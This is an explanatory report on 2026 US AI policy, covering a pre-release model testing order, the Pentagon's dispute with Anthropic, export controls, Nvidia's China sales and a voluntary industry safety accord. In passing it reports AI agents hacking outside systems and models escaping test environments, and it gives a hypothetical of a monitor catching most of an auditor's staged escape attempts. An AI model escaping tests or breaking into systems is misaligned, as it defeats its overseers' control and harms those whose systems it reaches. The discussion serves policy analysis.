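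Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, made the fullest argument for the order. They thought it about as mild as a government response could be, since it was voluntary, dealt mostly with the government's own defenses and ruled out licensing in so many words. Without it, they argued, officials would still get access to models, but through private deals on terms that changed from case to case. Businesses unsure about the risks might put off using the newest models. And if a serious AI attack came, a White House with no plan would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. (Frazier had earlier proposed a similar review period with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, so he was defending something close to his own idea.)

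They admitted that a participating company could ship up to three months later than a rival that didn't take part. They also admitted that officials who help choose the trusted partners can favor their friends, and that a secret threshold makes this hard to detect. They thought better security was worth these drawbacks.

Their point about improvisation answers Sacks better than any promise that the review would stay voluntary. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos more widely when no order was in place, so companies were choosing between government interference under written rules and interference without them.

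### The draft and the signed order compared

Trump signed the order in private on June 2, with no executives around him. These are the main provisions of the two versions:

| Provision | May draft | Signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of government systems and the Treasury-led clearinghouse (section 2) | 30-day deadlines for most tasks | The same |
| Commerce's part in designing the review (section 3) | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | They consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
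| Models covered (section 3(a)) | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability; the NSA's director decides | The same |
| Government access (section 3(b)) | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before the same point |
| Choice of trusted partners (section 3(b)) | Developer and government together | The same |
| Licensing (section 3(c)) | Nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | The same, word for word |
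| What happens if a model proves dangerous | No provision | No provision |
| Crime (section 4) | Attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | The same |

Only two changes matter, and the one about Commerce is slight because the secretary already oversaw the institute. The shorter window is a real concession, since industry officials had asked to cut the period by 76 days and got a 60-day cut.

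The bar on licensing was already in the draft Sacks objected to, so it was not a concession to him. It only prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licensing system, and does not limit their powers under other laws.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance. He called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document. Someone who thought the order was a mistake, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, agreed that it was a significant loss for Sacks's side.

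The phone call therefore achieved less than it seemed to on May 21. It delayed the order by 12 days and may have helped to shorten the window, but Sacks had already asked for a shorter window in his briefing, and companies had asked for one through ordinary channels. Trump did not accept his larger objection, that the government should not build a review system at all. No public account explains why Trump decided to sign. A White House official had said in May that the order was only postponed and that the president might well change his mind after another conversation, and perhaps he did.

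### How the order has worked since June

The process for carrying out the order was unfinished for the first two months, but the government still reviewed models during that time. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under powers unrelated to the order.

On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but said that, at the government's request, it was giving access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration gave its approval on July 8, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days late. On July 21 Google said it had also let the government see a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

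*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events show the review is voluntary in name only, because a company that has just watched the government pull a rival's products is unlikely to refuse a request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that officials have no public standards and that nothing would stop a president from delaying a company he dislikes while clearing its competitor.

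OpenAI's delay is good evidence for this, because the company openly disliked delaying and did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Sacks had predicted that voluntary review would turn into licensing under some future president, but something close to licensing arrived within a month under Trump. The main cause was pressure from export-control powers, which the government would have had without the order. The order's own review process did not yet exist.

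Officials finished that process, which they call the framework, by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not reveal the framework's contents, although the order classifies only the hacking benchmark and threshold, not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

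On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Uninvited companies did not learn what the rules were. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before August 4, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

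The benchmark is reasonably kept secret because it could show foreign hackers which abilities the NSA fears most. That reason does not apply to rules on how long a review lasts, who may see a company's code or how a developer applies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller developers had the more practical complaint that a company that has read the framework can plan its next model around it, while one that has not must guess whether to take part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. Companies that feared a federal review would hurt competition ended up with one that favors those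 that attended the preview.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a participating company could still share a model with foreign governments. The sharing question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 that spring and would need the same early access to test its successors.

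## Federal restrictions on AI companies and chip exports

While Trump was promising not to slow AI down, his officials blacklisted a leading AI company, forced two of its models off the market and repeatedly changed what the biggest AI chipmaker could sell to China. They did not cite extinction risk as a reason for any of this. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would not limit military use of its product. The Commerce Department was worried about foreign hackers, and it based its chip decisions mostly on trade and the race with China.

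### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details how the relationship broke down. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

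Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Neither argument depends on AI posing an extinction risk.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Biden had used the same act only to ask AI companies for reports. The two threats were inconsistent, since declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous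 to use, while forcing the company to supply it implied that the government couldn't do without it.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, calling Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Anthropic told the court that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

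The Pentagon had a serious argument that a military cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's detailed account of the later appeal, reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the case identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, also stresses the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

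That is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic also gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The 2010 law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott it, and that the government had illegally punished it for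 its public criticism. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying that they were "very close" to a contract.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to behave in certain ways could count as manipulation even if Anthropic's intentions were noble. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

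Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between meeting the secretary's demands and being blacklisted.

The two courts disagree about Hegseth's motive, and each has some evidence. His ultimatum concerned a contract term, which supports the appeals court. But he and Trump denounced the company's politics in their announcements, and a security problem would not explain a boycott of its unrelated business. The broad sanctions look like punishment, even if the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude came from an ordinary contract dispute.

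Both rulings remain in force, so the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems, but the rest of the government and the contractors' other businesses may. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

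Other technology companies saw a threat to themselves. Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists a brief supporting Anthropic from four of the industry's trade associations and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. CCIA, one of the four associations, argued afterwards in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors generally.

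OpenAI gained the most in the short run because it announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, it backed AI regulation, and it had kept its limits. The third reason is well documented. The first is an angry competitor's guess, though Trump's post about "Leftwing nut jobs" makes it more plausible.

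### The June 2026 restrictions

Relations had improved by April, when Amodei had what Anthropic described as productive talks at the White House about its new Mythos model. But on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was for selected organizations, and Fable 5 was for general use, with the same underlying abilities but more safeguards.

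The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the recalled model.

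Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something others may do freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers he relied on:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
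- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both legal grounds were weak. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies was also an odd basis for cutting off all Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

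The government was worried about hacking. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its full ability to find and exploit software flaws. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter named Chinese and Russian military intelligence as possible users.

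Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

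### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 trusted American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had promised in return to give federal officials new models to test before release and to assign staff to address their security concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses. The first promise is close to the pre-release testing that Trump's June 2 order had described as voluntary.

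OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners on June 26 and released it widely 13 days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, requested the limited release, and that officials would approve customers one by one. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

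Executives told Politico that the restrictions were worse than anything Biden had proposed, and they were right about the severity. Trump's officials forced two models off the market without a public standard for doing so, while Biden's reporting rule gave officials no power to stop a release. The executives' claim is weaker on duration, since the restrictions lasted less than three weeks and Biden's reporting rule would have continued indefinitely.

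The episode also shows the limits of what Trump's backers had secured in 2024. In their podcast that July, which Masnick quotes, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Andreessen said they had "confirmed" with him that he would repeal Biden's AI order, which Trump later did. Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. Horowitz added that government should regulate problems only after they appeared. By June 2026 officials believed such a problem had appeared, and the repeal of Biden's order had not limited their export powers.

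### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia's dealings with Trump are a better test of whether access matters, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had far more access than Amodei. In early 2025 the company's main product for China was the H20, a chip it had weakened to stay within Biden's export limits, and officials were considering banning that too. In early April Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and NPR reported a few days later that the White House had shelved the ban.

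The exemption ended on April 9, the day of NPR's report, when the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The company wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly for chips it could no longer sell there.

Huang kept arguing that export controls had failed, because they gave up a huge market and pushed China to develop its own chips. He met Trump at the White House on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. He met Trump again on August 6, and the Commerce Department began issuing the licences two days later.

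Trump charged Nvidia 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales in return for permission. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. AMD, a smaller rival, accepted the same terms for its own chip. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the 2018 export law bans fees for licence applications. Charging for permission also makes little sense when the control is meant to protect national security, because the payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

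Huang's meetings came just before both favorable decisions, but he was not the only influence. Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade agreement under which China would resume selling rare-earth magnets, which American factories badly needed. Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Critics in both parties replied that China was short of computing power and that even a weakened chip would help it run more AI. Huang may have persuaded Trump, or he may have given him a business argument for a concession Trump already wanted to make to China.

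Nvidia earned little from the deal. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On December 8, 2025, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, estimated that it was almost six times as powerful. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips to China. This time the government would take 25%, and in January 2026 it arranged to collect the money as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Using a tariff avoided some of the problems with taxing exports. The Commerce Department also required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped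 sales to China at half of Nvidia's American sales of the same chip.

This large concession is the best evidence that Huang's access mattered, but the sales still depended on Beijing's approval. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether the Chinese government would let the chips in.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

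The rule could hurt Chinese developers badly. Unnamed sources told the Business Times for its November story *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The rule is also bad for Nvidia, which sells chips to the data centers that rent them out. Huang had met Trump and Lutnick as recently as that summer, but his access to them did not prevent the rule.

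### What the companies wanted and what they got

| Company and dispute | Known gifts to Trump's causes | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, military use | None among the large gifts | Military work with two limits | Kept the limits and lost the work; a court blocked the wider ban |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The same | To keep both models on sale | An 18-day shutdown, ended after it made promises |
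| OpenAI, June 2026 | $1 million from Sam Altman for the inauguration; $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife for MAGA Inc. | An open launch of GPT-5.6 | A 13-day delay, by request |
| Nvidia, H20 | $1 million for the inauguration and an undisclosed sum for the ballroom | Uninterrupted sales to China | A four-month halt, then licences for 15% of revenue |
| Nvidia, H200 | The same | To sell stronger chips to China | Permission, for 25% and with a cap on volume |
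| Nvidia, rented chips | The same | Fewer export controls | A new licensing rule |

One reading of this record is that companies get exemptions through access to Trump. The company that made no large gifts to him got the harshest treatment, and Nvidia got several favorable decisions within days of its chief executive's meetings with him.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is from June 2026, when the government was worried about hacking by both companies' models. It sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but the difference could have a cause unrelated to donations. Anthropic was already selling Fable when the government became alarmed, and Bove cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to a request before its launch. The government might have sent OpenAI an order too if OpenAI had refused.

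The other reading is that officials with this much discretion are a danger to everyone, including their allies. Nvidia's experience strongly supports this reading. The company lost billions of dollars within weeks of the Mar-a-Lago dinner, paid for permission it had previously had for free, and then faced a new rule on its foreign customers. OpenAI's leaders had given far more money than Anthropic's, but OpenAI still could not launch its product on the day it had chosen.

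The record best fits a combination of these readings. Access seems to get a company a hearing and sometimes better terms, but it does not give lasting protection. It also matters more when officials decide case by case, because a company that receives a letter from Lutnick, rather than a published rule its lawyers can interpret, has to call him to find out what is allowed.

This gives even unfriendly companies a reason to seek access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Commerce shut down its models, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. The company was still suing the Pentagon when it promised to work more closely with the government.

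## The White House accord with AI companies of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or deadlines. It was the administration's main response to a month of warnings about extinction, which Trump had dismissed, and to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. By most accounts, the chief executive of one of the companies drafted it.

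### The industry regulator that stalled in August

The administration had considered a stronger measure that summer. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft executive order, which two people had seen, calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make the most advanced models. Officials circulated the draft for some weeks, but it stalled in August.

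The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms that polices American stockbrokers. It writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. A similar body for AI could hire people at industry salaries and update its rules much faster than Congress. It could also let the biggest companies write rules for their smaller rivals, which is the kind of regulatory capture that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting.

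FINRA's power comes from Congress, though. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to be a member, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. An executive order could have encouraged AI companies to set up a similar body, but it could not have made them join or stopped an expelled company from releasing a model.

### Zuckerberg's draft

The accord began at the White House state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between the two men. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, reported that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump.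 Huang helped gather support, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

The evidence for Zuckerberg's role in the accord is much better than the evidence that he helped to stop the testing order in May. Semafor had three sources and Politico had five, and although some may be the same people, their accounts agree. Meta denied the story in May but declined to comment to Politico on this one, and Zuckerberg promoted the accord to reporters himself.

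The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", the same answer he and Huang had given to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier that month. Of the measures Amodei had proposed, the accord includes only outside audits.

Zuckerberg's seat at a state dinner let him supply much of the wording of a federal policy within about a week. His access probably had less effect on the policy's direction. Trump already preferred self-policing, his officials had been working on a form of it all summer, and the companies had to accept the wording of a voluntary agreement. Zuckerberg probably did not owe his seat to Meta's $1 million for the inauguration, since a state dinner would normally include the head of a company that size.

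### The lunch and the driveway

More than a dozen technology executives came to the lunch on September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections. Afterwards Trump led them out to the White House driveway, where they stood behind him while he took reporters' questions for about half an hour. "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," he said of the agreement, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

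Gold and Talcott (2026), who had not yet seen the document, reported that afternoon in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The text Trump posted late that evening included no such consequences.

### What the companies agreed to

The text runs to 308 words, by the count in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an Associated Press story. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes it at the greatest length. After the opening principle, the accord goes through these steps:

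1. Companies that train and deploy frontier models need robust processes for resolving problems promptly.
2. In the first layer, each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
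3. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
4. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
5. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.
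6. The companies meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.
7. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies commit themselves to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

The phrase about hacking came from recent experience. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed cases of their own models escaping test environments.

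The accord covers more of the loss-of-control problem than Trump's June testing order, which deals only with hacking abilities before release. It also covers alignment, and it applies during training, when a dangerous system could do harm before anyone tried to sell it. But none of its four layers includes a test result that would oblige a company to stop training or hold back a release. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, such a threshold is the most important thing to settle in advance, because extinction is irreversible.

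The line about future law commits nobody, since "it may make sense" is compatible with never doing it. It still has some value, because the six companies will have trouble arguing that audits are impractical or too expensive if Congress takes up a bill requiring them.

### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was busy with its annual developer conference.

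Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. Bezos, Amazon's founder, is no longer its chief executive and may not have had the authority to commit the company, but Nadella runs Microsoft. The missing signatures matter because both companies build their own models and run many of the data centers that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on.

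Past donations don't distinguish the companies that signed the accord from those that didn't. Amazon and Microsoft both gave money for Trump's ballroom but did not sign, while Anthropic signed and had made no large gifts.

### Auditors, publication and breaches

Each company picks and presumably pays its own auditor. The accord doesn't define "independent", list acceptable auditors or set a minimum for how much of a model an auditor must be able to examine.

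Publicly traded companies also pay their own financial auditors, and that works tolerably well because of laws that the executives at the lunch had no power to pass. Independent directors must hire the auditor, and the company must publish the auditor's opinion every year. An official board inspects auditing firms and can ban bad ones, and investors misled by a false opinion can sue. Financial auditors also work from an agreed rulebook, which AI evaluators don't have yet, so two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether its controls work.

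The accord doesn't require companies to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee and can stay there. That makes it hard to see how the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, as the signatories claim, unless companies release more than they promised.

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which in practice means that no court will enforce it. The closest thing to a legal sanction is federal consumer law, which forbids companies to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often acted against firms that broke their own promises, and its case against Facebook, now Meta, over users' privacy ended in a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The FTC could try a similar case against a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never commissioned one. It would struggle against a company whose audit was weak, because a word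 like "robust" is too vague to prove false.

### A hypothetical failed control

Suppose a company is ten days from releasing a new AI agent. One of the company's controls is a monitor meant to stop the agent from reaching outside computers during tests. An auditor stages 200 escape attempts, and the monitor catches 170.

The auditor takes the result to the company, and they first have to agree on whether anything has failed. Under the accord, a control passes if it is operating as intended, and the company decides what is intended. If the company set a target of catching 80% of attempts, a monitor that catches 85% passes.

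If the target was 95%, the control failed. The internal team must then ensure that it is fixed, and the board committee receives a report. The committee must also ensure a repair, but there is no deadline. It could postpone the release until the monitor works, or let the release go ahead and accept a promise of a better monitor next month. Either would be consistent with the accord.

The accord does not require anyone to tell CAISI, customers or the other five signatories about it, and the auditor has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor objects too strongly, the company may hire a different one the following year.

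Biden's proposed reporting rule would have done a little better, because the government would have learned the test results if the model was large enough and the Commerce Department had asked for them. If the department had asked on the day of the audit, the company would have had 30 days to answer. By that deadline the agent would have been on sale for almost three weeks, and the department could not have used the rule to withdraw it.

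The board committee is the most useful part of the arrangement. On the day of the lunch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Having the safety team report directly to independent directors is designed for that situation. The directors would also have a selfish reason to act. In Delaware, where most large American companies have traditionally incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore a clear warning, such as a written report of a failed control.

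The protection varies between companies. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee there would struggle to overrule him. The four layers also don't protect employees who raise the alarm. On October 8, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work".

### Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023

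Biden tried a similar approach before Trump. On July 21, 2023, he announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

| | Biden's commitments | Trump's accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 in the end | Six |
| Testing | Internal and outside attempts to make models misbehave, before release | Controls during training and use; outside audits of whether they work |
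| Stolen models | Protect unreleased weights from theft | No specific promise |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings of the companies |
| Publication | Reports on the abilities and limits of major new models | None required |
| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee receives the audit reports |
| Wider harms | Labels for AI-generated content; research on bias and privacy | None |
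| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

Biden's 2023 commitments are broader and more open than Trump's accord, but they never made clear who at a company would answer for a failure. Trump's accord has a better chain of responsibility inside each company.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

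These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also get zero. Some commitments did produce visible results. Within a week of the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry forum on frontier safety, and the leading developers now routinely publish reports on their new models. Companies generally did best where success was visible and required fairly few resources. The accord's audits meet neither condition, which is a reason to expect less from them.

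Of the six companies in Trump's accord, only xAI had not signed Biden's commitments. The other five had promised outside testing three years earlier, and several were already doing it. On paper those promises still stand, because the companies agreed to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect, and Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel them. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed Biden's commitments but are not part of Trump's accord, therefore also remain committed to outside testing.

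### What supporters and critics made of it

In a post on X that Basu quotes, Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Huang said that trust and innovation don't conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". At industry events in San Francisco the following week, investors and founders were delighted with the government's hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits.

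Supporters can make a better case than these quotations suggest. Congress had passed no law on frontier models in the three years since the first warnings, while the accord took about a week. It brought together companies whose leaders had argued publicly all month about whether their products could kill everyone. Detailed rules might also have become outdated, as the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order did. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to find better safety methods.

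Critics in the same article objected mainly that the accord was voluntary. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves after the hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of developers' decisions.

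Pascal's point about the race is hard for the accord's supporters to answer. A company that finds a serious problem and delays a release loses customers to one that doesn't look very hard for problems. Cautious companies would lose fewer customers if all companies had to meet the same standard, but the accord lets each company set its own.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and noted that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. An annual audit could easily describe a model the company had already replaced.

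Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord a start, and Amodei added that how to address the technology's "very real risks" was still under discussion. He may have signed because an accord with audits was better than none, or because refusing would have hurt a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court and about to sell shares. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, warned outside the White House that the public would not accept one set of rules for the technology industry and another for everyone else.

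### The board, the overseer and the audits since September

Trump also said on the driveway that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

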